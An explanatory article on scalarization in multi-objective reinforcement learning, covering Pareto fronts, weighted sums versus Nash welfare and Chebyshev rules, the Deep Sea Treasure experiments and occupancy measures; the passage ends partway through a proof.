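# Linear and nonlinear scalarization in multi-objective reinforcement learning

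## Reward vectors, policies and scalarization

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment one step at a time, receives a number called the reward after each action, and learns by trial and error to collect more reward in total. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is a vector with one component per objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* by Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) gives the example of a reservoir operator who wants electricity from the turbines, water for the farms downstream and a low risk of flooding. The agent needs a rule, called a scalarization function or utility function, that turns a vector into a single score. The simplest is the weighted sum, or linear scalarization, which multiplies each component by a fixed weight and adds the results. Nonlinear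 scalarizations include the product of the components and the smallest component. The choice between linear and nonlinear functions affects which behaviour scores highest and how hard that behaviour is to learn.

### The case of one reward

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, the situations the agent can be in; a set of actions $A$; a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; a reward function $R(s,a,s')$; a probability distribution over starting states; and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action.

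A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule of behaviour. In the simplest case it assigns one action to every state. A run of the policy produces a sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and the return of that run is their discounted sum:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives one step later and about 3.5 if ten steps later. Problems that end after a fixed number of steps often don't use discounting. Transitions can be random, so the return can vary from run to run. The value of a policy is therefore its expected return.

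Most algorithms in the field rest on the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(s,a) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

Here $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to action $a$ in state $s$. The value of a state is the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. For the best achievable value $V^*$, a maximum over actions replaces the average over actions:

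$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big]$$

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 and stop, or take a reward of 1 and move to a state worth 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second option is better because it is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$. The agent does not need to know what rewards it received earlier in the run to make this choice, because they add the same amount to both options and cannot change their order.

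That argument depends on the return being a sum. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) single out this assumption in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* because some multi-objective problems violate it. When it holds, an algorithm can find the best action state by state. Q-learning, one of the best-known methods, does this by estimating the value of each action in each state from experience. By a classical theorem, an infinite-horizon problem with one additive, discounted reward always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

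### Vectors and partial order

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) differs from an MDP only in its reward, as Vamplew, Foale and colleagues note in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Each step yields a vector $\mathbf{r}_t$ of $n$ numbers rather than a single number. The return of a run is the vector $\mathbf{G} = \sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t$, and the value of a policy is its average return over runs, $\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]$.

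The components of a reward vector may represent one person's goals, such as low cost and short travel time, or the interests of different people. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, treat each component as the utility of one user, to whom the agent should be fair. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, assign a component to each stakeholder, which can be a demographic group or a distinct set of values.

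One can also think of the reward vector's components as parts of a single agent, each with its own interest, though this reading is more contentious. Some researchers treat each objective as a small agent and choose the policy by a vote or by a Nash equilibrium, in which no party gains by changing only its own choice. Hayes and colleagues reply that objectives are not agents. Voting rules and equilibria exist to balance parties with separate utilities, whereas one person's objectives can differ in importance and interact, and an equilibrium may be worse for every objective than some other available outcome. Hayes and colleagues do accept the reverse, in which an altruistic agent counts other agents' welfare among its own objectives.

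Whatever the components mean, vectors bring a difficulty that single numbers do not have. Take four policies for a problem with two objectives, with these value vectors:

- A: (13, 0)
- B: (9, 3)
- C: (5, 5)
- D: (8, 2)

B is better than D on both objectives, so someone who cares only about these objectives has no reason to choose D. Among A, B and C, each gain on one objective comes with a loss on the other, so the values alone don't determine which is best. Value vectors therefore give only a partial order over policies.

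The relation between B and D is Pareto dominance. A policy $\pi$ dominates a policy $\pi'$ if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

$$V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi'} \text{ for all } i, \quad \text{and} \quad V_j^{\pi} > V_j^{\pi'} \text{ for some } j$$

The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, here A, B and C. The term also refers to the set of their value vectors. When nobody can state the trade-off in advance, an algorithm may have to find the whole front or a good part of it. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport planner who weighs delays against pollution credits whose price changes daily. Computing a set of policies once and picking from it each morning takes less computation than planning afresh every day. If the trade-off is known from the start, a scalarization function can also rank the policies that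 dominance leaves unordered, and one policy is enough.

### Four classes of policy

The value vectors an agent can achieve depend on the kind of policy it may use. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same circumstances, while a stochastic policy chooses its action at random with set probabilities. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy also depends on what happened earlier in the run.

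Fan and colleagues illustrate the role of memory with an assistant that buys groceries for a household whose members disagree about dessert. Suppose the household has two members, Ann and Ben, the assistant buys one dessert a week, and the state is the same every week.

| | Stationary | History-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | Buys Ann's favourite every week | Buys for whoever has had fewer favourites so far, and for Ann if they are level |
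| **Stochastic** | Tosses a fair coin every week | Draws at random, with better odds for whoever is behind |

A policy that serves Ann in odd weeks and Ben in even weeks also belongs in the right-hand column, because the time is not part of the state.

Designers can move a policy from the right-hand column to the left by writing the memory into the state. A common choice is the accumulated reward, the discounted sum of the reward vectors received so far:

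$$\mathbf{r}^{acc}_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i \mathbf{r}_i$$

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) uses the established term "augmented state" for the original state together with this sum. A policy that is stationary on augmented states can still react to the past. However, augmentation enlarges the state space, and the agent must keep receiving or estimating its rewards after training.

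These distinctions hardly matter with one reward, because of the theorem about optimal policies, but they do matter with several. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a proposition that stochastic policies can reach outcomes that deterministic ones cannot, so a search for fair solutions among deterministic policies alone may miss the best. If only averages matter, randomness can also replace memory. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) builds on a theorem that stationary policies, including stochastic ones, achieve every expected return vector that any policy can achieve. Individual runs can still be uneven. The assistant with the coin treats Ann and Ben alike on average, but in one month out of eight it buys the same person's favourite four weeks in a row.

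### Why weighted sums lead back to ordinary reinforcement learning

A weighted sum scores a value vector as $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi}$, where the weights are usually positive and add up to 1. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals. If each component counts the kilos of one mineral and each weight is proportional to that mineral's price per kilo, the weighted sum is proportional to the mine's revenue. Few objectives have a market price, but a weight still sets how much one more unit of an objective adds to the score, regardless of how much of it there already is.

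Two lines of algebra reduce the problem to the familiar one:

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{w} \cdot \sum_t \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t\Big]$$

$$= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t)\Big]$$

The first line moves the weights inside the expectation, since a weighted sum of averages is the average of the weighted sums. The second moves them inside the sum over time, which is also linear. The result is the expected return of an MDP with scalar reward $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t$ at each step. The Bellman equation and all standard MDP algorithms therefore apply, and for any fixed weights some deterministic stationary policy is optimal.

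Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of one scalar reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a related result about multi-objective rules that rank policies by their value vectors. If the states, actions, transitions and discount factor of a MOMDP stay the same, a single reward function can rank all policies exactly as such a rule does only if the rule's ranking is that of a weighted sum. Ranking policies by their worst objective, for example, has no scalar equivalent unless the same objective is lowest under every policy.

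The result concerns whether a scalar reward can reproduce a whole ranking of policies, which is a demanding requirement. If the reward only has to make one particular deterministic stationary policy optimal, a suitable scalar reward always exists. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement because training rarely finds the true optimum in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. Another reason is that a designer would often need to know the right policy already to write a reward that makes it optimal.

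### Nonlinear rules

In the formulas below, $\mathbf{v}$ is a vector of returns or values with $n$ components.

**Nash welfare** is the geometric mean of the components:

$$N(\mathbf{v}) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^n v_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

The product of the components and the sum of their logarithms rank vectors in the same order. If any component is zero, the product is zero. Changing the units of one objective, say from hours to minutes, multiplies every product by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged, so nobody has to tune the relative scales. The components must not be negative, so an objective recorded as a negative reward has to be shifted upwards first, and the size of the shift can alter the ranking.

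**The minimum**, or egalitarian welfare, is the score of the worst-off component:

$$m(\mathbf{v}) = \min_i v_i$$

Scalarizing by the minimum uses only the smallest component, so (5, 5) and (9, 5) tie although the second dominates the first. Fan and colleagues describe a version that breaks such ties by comparing the next smallest component.

Nash welfare and the minimum belong to one family, the generalized means, which Kim and colleagues use to compare notions of fairness:

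$$M_p(\mathbf{v}) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, a weighted sum with equal weights. As $p$ falls towards 0 it approaches Nash welfare, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The lower $p$ is, the more the small components count.

**A threshold with priority order** suits requirements such as "I need to get there in 30 minutes, and after that I want it cheap". Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define it for any number of objectives. With two objectives and a threshold $\tau$ on the first, $\mathbf{u}$ ranks above $\mathbf{v}$ if

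$$\min(u_1, \tau) > \min(v_1, \tau), \quad \text{or the two are equal and } u_2 > v_2$$

Anything the first objective gains beyond $\tau$ counts for nothing. This is an order of comparison and not yet a single score. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, write a related rule as a function, for a delivery task in which $v_1$ is the probability of success and $v_2$ is the time taken with a minus sign:

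$$f(\mathbf{v}) = \begin{cases} v_2 & \text{if } v_1 > 0.88 \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this function, all policies that miss the threshold are equally bad, while Tercan and Prabhu's order still distinguishes a policy just below the threshold from one far below it.

**Chebyshev scalarization** measures how far a vector falls short of an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$, for instance the best value attainable on each objective taken alone. The score is the largest weighted shortfall, and lower is better:

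$$C(\mathbf{v}) = \max_i w_i\,|z_i - v_i|$$

Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023) give this form in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*. Roijers and colleagues reverse the sign so that higher is better. They also include a very small multiple of the summed shortfalls, which keeps a dominated vector from tying with the one that dominates it.

Applied to the three policies on the Pareto front of the earlier example, the rules disagree:

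| Rule | A (13, 0) | B (9, 3) | C (5, 5) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 6.5 | 6 | 5 | A |
| Nash welfare | 0 | 5.2 | 5 | B |
| Minimum | 0 | 3 | 5 | C |
| Threshold of 8 on the first objective, then the second | 8, then 0 | 8, then 3 | 5, then 5 | B |
| Chebyshev, ideal point (13, 5), weights 0.5 and 0.5 (lower is better) | 2.5 | 2 | 4 | B |

The best policy depends on the parameters as much as on the rule. A threshold of 10 would make A the best policy, and a threshold of 5 would make C the best. The weighted sum can also select the other two policies, B with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and C with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. In some other problems, the weighted sum cannot select certain points on the Pareto front, whatever the weights.

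### Where to apply the function

Applying a nonlinear function to a sum of rewards generally gives a different result from applying it to each reward and then summing, so it matters when the function is applied. Roijers and colleagues give an example with the Chebyshev rule. Let the ideal point be (3, 3), both weights 0.5, and the rewards of two successive steps (0, 3) and (3, 0), without discounting. The total equals the ideal point, so its shortfall is 0, but each step scored by itself has a shortfall of 1.5. The scores of single steps do not add up to the score of the run, which is why the ordinary Bellman equation fails for such rules.

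Researchers therefore usually score whole returns, and they do so in one of two ways. For a scalarization function $u$, the scalarized expected return (SER) averages the return vectors over runs and then applies the function:

$$\text{SER:} \quad \max_{\pi}\; u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}^{\pi}]\big)$$

The expected scalarized return (ESR) applies the function to the return of each run and then averages the scores:

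$$\text{ESR:} \quad \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G}^{\pi})\big]$$

With a weighted sum, scoring the expected return gives the same value as taking the expected score of the return, since $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}^{\pi}] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{G}^{\pi}]$. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) adds a third criterion, which scores every step and sums the scores. A weighted sum leads to the same optimal policy under all three criteria, but with a nonlinear function each criterion may have a different optimal policy.

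## A taxi with three time slots: the balanced outcome no weighted sum selects

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives a small example of an outcome on the Pareto front that no weighted sum selects. An autonomous taxi serves two neighbourhoods, A and B. It starts in A and has three time slots before it must recharge. In each slot it can give a ride within its current neighbourhood or drive empty to the other one. A ride in A earns the reward (1, 0), a ride in B earns (0, 1), and an empty drive earns (0, 0). Rewards are not discounted.

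Two options in each of three slots make eight plans. Three of them form the Pareto front:

- three rides in A: (3, 0)
- a ride in A, the drive to B, a ride in B: (1, 1)
- the drive to B, then two rides there: (0, 2)

The other five do worse. Two rides in A followed by a drive to B, for example, yield (2, 0), which (3, 0) dominates.

Suppose a designer wants the taxi to choose (1, 1) and looks for weights that bring this about. With a weight of $w$ on A and $1-w$ on B, the three outcomes score

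$$3w, \qquad w + (1-w) = 1, \qquad 2(1-w)$$

For (1, 1) to be the best, $3w$ must be at most 1, so $w$ can be no more than 1/3. But $2(1-w)$ must also be at most 1, so $w$ can be no less than 1/2. No number satisfies both conditions. As $w$ rises, $3w$ rises and $2(1-w)$ falls, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at $w = 0.4$, where both are 1.2. Since (1, 1) always scores 1, it is at least 0.2 below the highest score whatever the weights.

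Missing the balanced outcome is a defect only if somebody wants it. A company that earns a fixed fare per ride in each neighbourhood and cares only about that income loses nothing by ignoring (1, 1). Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who does want balance. One site has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and a third has some of both but less overall. The owner prefers the third site because it partly satisfies two clients. If no weights favour that site, the owner is using a nonlinear scalarization function, knowingly or not.

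### Which outcomes a weighted sum can select

On a graph with rides in A on the horizontal axis and rides in B on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum $c$ lie on a straight line, $w v_1 + (1-w) v_2 = c$. The weights set the line's tilt, and increasing $c$ moves it outward. The best outcome is the last one the line touches as $c$ increases. At $w = 0.4$, the line touches (1, 1) first, then (3, 0) and (0, 2) at the same time. A steeper line touches (3, 0) last, and a flatter one touches (0, 2) last.

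The taxi's choice therefore jumps from two rides in B and none in A at $w = 0.39$ to three rides in A and none in B at $w = 0.41$. *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) lists such jumps among the practical drawbacks of linear methods, along with their failure to find balanced solutions.

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For the taxi's eight plans, it is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2), and (1, 1) lies inside it. In general, let $V = \{\mathbf{v}^1, \dots, \mathbf{v}^m\}$ be any finite set of value vectors and $\mathbf{v}^*$ one of them. Some non-negative weights, not all zero, make $\mathbf{v}^*$ a best outcome exactly when no point in the convex hull of $V$ is greater than $\mathbf{v}^*$ on every objective.

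One half of the proof takes only a line of algebra. Suppose a weighted average $\mathbf{u} = \sum_k \lambda_k \mathbf{v}^k$, with coefficients $\lambda_k \ge 0$ that add up to 1, is greater than $\mathbf{v}^*$ on every objective. Then for any permitted weights $\mathbf{w}$,

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}^* < \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{u} = \sum_k \lambda_k\, (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}^k) \le \max_k\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}^k$$

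The last step holds because an average of scores cannot exceed the highest of them. So some outcome in $V$ always beats $\mathbf{v}^*$.

For the other half, suppose no point of the hull is greater than $\mathbf{v}^*$ on every objective. Let $Q$ be the set of all vectors that are. The hull and $Q$ are both convex and have no point in common, so by the separating hyperplane theorem a flat boundary (a line, if there are two objectives) can be drawn between them. In symbols, there are weights $\mathbf{w}$, not all zero, and a number $c$ such that

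$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} \le c \le \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{q} \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{h} \text{ in the hull and every } \mathbf{q} \text{ in } Q$$

No weight can be negative, because $Q$ contains vectors with arbitrarily large components, and a negative weight would make $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{q}$ less than $c$ for some $\mathbf{q}$ in $Q$. $Q$ also contains vectors arbitrarily close to $\mathbf{v}^*$, so $c \le \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}^*$. Every point of the hull therefore scores at most $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{v}^*$, so $\mathbf{v}^*$ is a best outcome for these weights.

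In the taxi problem, no weighted sum selects (1, 1) because it is worse in both objectives than the average $0.4 \times (3,0) + 0.6 \times (0,2) = (1.2, 1.2)$. No single plan achieves this average, but a taxi that chose between the two plans at random with these probabilities would achieve it in expectation. In the earlier example with policies A (13, 0), B (9, 3) and C (5, 5), some weights select B because it lies above (9, 2.5), the midpoint of A and C. If B were worth (9, 2), it would still be on the Pareto front, but no weights would select it.

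These facts determine how many policies an algorithm has to find when nobody knows the weights in advance. Roijers and colleagues define a coverage set as a set of policies that includes a best one for every choice of weights. For weighted sums they call it a convex coverage set, and for the taxi it needs only the plans worth (3, 0) and (0, 2). If the taxi could also achieve (1.5, 1), which lies on the line between those two, it would tie with them at $w = 0.4$ but never beat both, so the set could leave it out. A Pareto coverage set must contain, for every policy, one that equals or dominates it, so for the taxi it needs all three plans. A company that computed only the convex coverage set could not offer the balanced plan to a customer who later asked for it.

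### Two rules that select (1, 1)

Nash welfare is 0 for (3, 0), 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 2), so it selects the balanced plan. The points with Nash welfare 1 form a curve that bends towards the origin and never meets the axes, so (3, 0) and (0, 2) lie below it. Even (300, 0) would lie below it. Giving up one ride for the sake of balance may be reasonable, but giving up 298 is much harder to defend.

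Nash welfare has no weights to adjust, so it always selects the same outcome from a given set. The Chebyshev rule has weights, and different weights can select different parts of the front. With the taxi's best values, (3, 2), as the ideal point and weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the largest weighted shortfall is smallest for (1, 1):

| Outcome | Weighted shortfall in A | Weighted shortfall in B | Score (lower is better) |
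|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| (1, 1) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The weights come from a recipe that works for any point on any front. Take a target $\mathbf{v}^*$ and an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$ that is better than the target on every objective, and set each weight in proportion to one over the target's shortfall:

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{z_i - v^*_i}$$

The target plan, worth (1, 1), falls short by 2 in A and by 1 in B, so the weights are proportional to 1/2 and 1, which gives 1/3 and 2/3. These weights make the target's weighted shortfalls equal. An outcome with a lower score would need a smaller shortfall on every objective, so it would dominate the target. If the target is on the Pareto front, no such outcome exists, whatever the shape of the front.

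On the graph, the Chebyshev rule moves a right-angled corner down and to the left from the ideal point until it meets an outcome. Unlike the straight line of a weighted sum, the corner can reach an outcome inside a dent in the front.

Ties limit this result slightly. If (1, 1) and (1, 1.5) were both available, they would have the same shortfall in A, and the weights above would give them the same score even though the second is better. So the rule can select a weakly dominated outcome, one that another outcome beats on some objectives and equals on the rest. The version Roijers and colleagues use avoids such ties, and Patrice Perny and Paul Weng showed in 2010 that the outcomes it can select are exactly those on the Pareto front.

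### Deep Sea Treasure

Researchers encountered the gap in learning experiments long before the taxi example. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that scalarization is fundamentally limited as a way to find policies on the front, and that a learning system should produce a set of policies that approximates the front. They supported this with three new test problems with known fronts, so researchers can count the policies an algorithm misses.

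The most widely used problem of this kind is Deep Sea Treasure. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, describe it as a grid of 10 by 11 cells, of which a submarine can reach 60. It starts in the top left corner and moves one cell up, down, left or right at a time. Every step costs 1 on the time objective, and the run ends when the submarine reaches one of ten treasures. More valuable treasures lie further away:

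| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |

Without discounting, the shortest route to each treasure is on the Pareto front. A straight line from the nearest treasure to the furthest rises by 123 in value over 18 steps, or about 6.8 per step. At 14 steps the line is at about 90, but the treasure there is worth only 50. The other seven treasures in between also lie below the line, so weighted sums can select only the nearest and the furthest.

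In 2013, Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé tested in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* whether Chebyshev scores could do better inside Q-learning. Their agent keeps a separate estimate of the future discounted reward for each state, action and objective. It applies the Chebyshev formula to these estimates and takes the action with the lowest score, but explores on one step in ten on average. The ideal point $\mathbf{z}$ moves during training because, for each objective, it is the best value so far plus a constant, which they set to 4 in Deep Sea Treasure. They trained agents with eleven pairs of weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, over 50 trials of 500 iterations, with a discount factor of 0.9. In a second test, Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley while keeping down the time and the number of accelerations and reversals. Its front has 470 policies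 and both bulges and dents, and they used 64 combinations of weights.

| | Weighted sum | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure: optimal policies found, out of 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Deep Sea Treasure: average hypervolume | 762 | 938 |
| Mountain Car: non-dominated policies found | 25 | 38 |

Hypervolume is the area (or volume) between the outcomes found and a fixed poor reference point, so higher is better. The complete front of Deep Sea Treasure has a hypervolume of 1,155.

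The weighted sum did exactly as well as the shape of the Pareto front allows. With a discount factor of 0.9, the treasure of 124 is worth about 18.6, and the 19 steps to reach it carry a time penalty of about 8.6. For the nearest treasure, both figures are 1. The far treasure therefore scores higher whenever the weight on treasure is above about 0.30. Seven of the eleven weights are above that figure and four are not, which matches the split Van Moffaert and colleagues observed.

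The eight policies found with Chebyshev scores are harder to interpret. If an agent minimized the score exactly, using discounted returns and an ideal point 4 above the best of them, the eleven weights would lead to only five treasures, those worth 1, 5, 16, 50 and 124. Van Moffaert and colleagues also trained with one fixed pair of weights, 0.4 on time and 0.6 on treasure. The weighted sum always led to the treasure worth 124, while the Chebyshev agent learned six different policies. They present this as an advantage because it gives users more choice. But a fixed function has only one best outcome on a given front, apart from ties, so some of the variety must have come from learning that had not settled or from the moving ideal point, rather than from the function's ability to reach dents in the front.

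A later replication fits this reading. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, ran the same method on Deep Sea Treasure with eleven weights, the same discount factor and constant, 400,000 training steps and ten trials. The weighted sum again ended with two policies, and the Chebyshev agents with only three, usually the two extremes and one other. Both methods found more policies during training but then lost them.

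Shah and Jeewa also tried Pareto Q-learning, which learns without a scalarization function. It found nine policies and missed only the treasure worth 24, because of discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 24 is worth 6.78 with a time penalty of 7.46, while the 16 is worth 6.89 with a penalty of 6.13. The 16 is better on both objectives, so the discounted front has nine points, and Pareto Q-learning found them all. Discounting probably also explains why the 2013 Chebyshev agents reached the 24 in only 0.001% of cases, which Van Moffaert and colleagues attributed to the coarse steps between weights.

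The order reversed in a second environment, Four-Room, a larger grid in which the agent collects three kinds of objects. With 64 combinations of weights, the weighted sum found 12 non-dominated policies with a hypervolume of 71, and the Chebyshev rule found 9 with a hypervolume of 49. Nobody knows the true front of Four-Room, so the experiment doesn't show how many policies each method missed.

Deep Sea Treasure is a narrow test. Cassimon and colleagues point out that a complete table of its states and actions has only about 240 entries, and that the treasure values differ between publications. One set of values makes the front convex, so it has no concave regions where weighted sums would miss solutions.

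### What goes wrong inside Q-learning

The proof that Chebyshev scores can reach every point applies to a choice among complete outcomes, but Q-learning chooses one action at a time and compares only the rewards still to come. The Bellman equation fails for Chebyshev scores, so learning is not guaranteed to converge to the best policy. A year after the first experiments, Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) acknowledged in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* that the method "lacks theoretical guarantees".

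Deep Sea Treasure shows how this can happen even when every estimate is correct. Suppose there is no discounting, the ideal point is a treasure of 125 and 0 steps, and the weights are chosen to favour the treasure worth 50. The recipe above gives weights of 1/75 for treasure and 1/14 for time, before rescaling. From the start, the 50 scores 1, the 74 scores 17/14 or 1.21, and the 124 scores 19/14 or 1.36. The submarine sets off to the right. After four steps the 50 still scores 1, because its treasure shortfall hasn't changed. But the 74 is now only 13 steps away and scores 0.93, so the submarine changes its target. Six steps later, if it has moved eight cells right and two down in total, the 124 scores better than the 74. The submarine finishes at the 124, which had the worst score of the three at the start, because at each cell it ignores the time it has already spent. The same drift may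 partly explain why the agents in the 2025 replication so often ended at the extremes.

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, identified two further problems, the first of which they call value function interference. Suppose the ideal point is (4, 4), both weights are 1/2, lower scores are better, and an agent chooses between two doors. Behind the first door it can take either (4, 0) or (0, 4), both of which score 2. Behind the second it gets (1, 1), which scores 1.5. Q-learning programs usually break ties at random, so the estimate for the first door settles near the average, (2, 2), which scores 1. The agent therefore chooses the first door and gets a result that scores 2. This cannot happen with a weighted sum, because the average of two tied outcomes has the same score as each of them.

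Vamplew and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a similar problem with three objectives and a different nonlinear function. When they replaced random tie-breaking with a fixed order, the number of trials that ended in the wrong policy fell by 1,493, almost 30% of all trials. Some settings still failed in most or all trials, probably because the action that looks best can change repeatedly during training, which blends different outcomes as random tie-breaking does.

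The second problem is overestimation, a tendency of Q-learning. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, a weighted sum still ranks the actions correctly, but a nonlinear function may not. Vamplew and colleagues tested this on DST-Mixed, a variant of Deep Sea Treasure in which weighted sums can select four of the ten policies on the front. They treated choosing among the ten policies as a single decision with known values, drew the parameters of each scalarization function at random 1,000 times, and added a constant error to all values. The weighted sum made no mistakes, while the Chebyshev rule made more as the error grew, and a rule with a time threshold made the most. When the errors differed between policies, the weighted sum made mistakes too, though fewer than the other two. When these differing errors were large, however, the Chebyshev rule lost slightly less than the weighted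 sum, relative to the worst possible choice.

Van Moffaert and Nowé proposed Pareto Q-learning in 2014 to avoid choosing weights during training. For each state and action, it stores a set of non-dominated value vectors instead of a single vector, and a user can pick from the set afterwards. With enough exploration, it can learn the whole front of deterministic policies, including non-stationary ones. The sets take a lot of memory, and Shah and Jeewa could not run the algorithm on Four-Room because the environment has too many state-action pairs.

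## Tossing a coin between policies: when weighted sums are enough

The taxi's eight plans are all deterministic. Suppose the taxi may also toss a fair coin before it sets out. On heads it gives three rides in A, and on tails it drives to B and gives two rides there. Its average over many runs is

$$\tfrac12\,(3,0) + \tfrac12\,(0,2) = (1.5,\ 1)$$

This dominates (1, 1), the balanced plan that no weighted sum selects. A coin that lands heads with probability $p$ gives an average of $(3p,\ 2-2p)$, which also dominates (1, 1) for any $p$ from 1/3 to 1/2. Once the taxi may use coins, the Pareto front is the straight line from (3, 0) to (0, 2), and (1, 1) is no longer on it. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, every point on that line scores 1.2 and nothing scores higher, so every point on the front is optimal for a weighted sum.

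A mixture policy picks one of several deterministic policies at random and then follows it. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a convex coverage set is enough when stochastic policies are acceptable and only average returns count, because mixtures of its members equal or dominate every other policy. For example, a company that has computed only the plans worth (3, 0) and (0, 2) can serve a customer who wants balance by tossing a fair coin between them, which yields (1.5, 1) on average and so beats a plan worth (1, 1).

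Following a mixture policy requires remembering how the coin landed. If the grocery assistant tossed a coin only once, it would buy either Ann's favourite or Ben's favourite every week. If it tosses again each week, it needs no memory, and its expected return is the same. In any finite problem where all objectives share one discount factor, a stationary policy can match a mixture's expected return in this way. The proof also shows why the set of achievable expected returns is convex.

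### Occupancy measures

Fix a probability distribution $\mu$ over starting states. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted frequency with which the policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there:

$$x^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes these numbers add up to 1. If $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$ is the expected reward vector for taking action $a$ in state $s$, the value of the policy is

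$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} x^{\pi}(s,a)\,\mathbf{r}(s,a)$$

Value vectors are therefore linear in occupancy measures, so averaging two occupancy measures also averages their value vectors. We still need to show that some policy has the averaged occupancy measure.

Every occupancy measure satisfies one balance equation for each state $s'$:

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,T(s,a,s')$$

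The left side is the frequency of being in $s'$. The right side adds the frequency of starting there to the frequency of arriving from some state one step earlier. The equations are linear, so if two measures satisfy them, every weighted average of the two does as well. Now take any non-negative solution $x$ and define a stationary policy by

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)}$$

with an arbitrary choice in states where the denominator is zero. Once the policy is fixed and $\gamma < 1$, the balance equations have only one solution. That solution is $x$, so $x$ is the occupancy measure of this policy.

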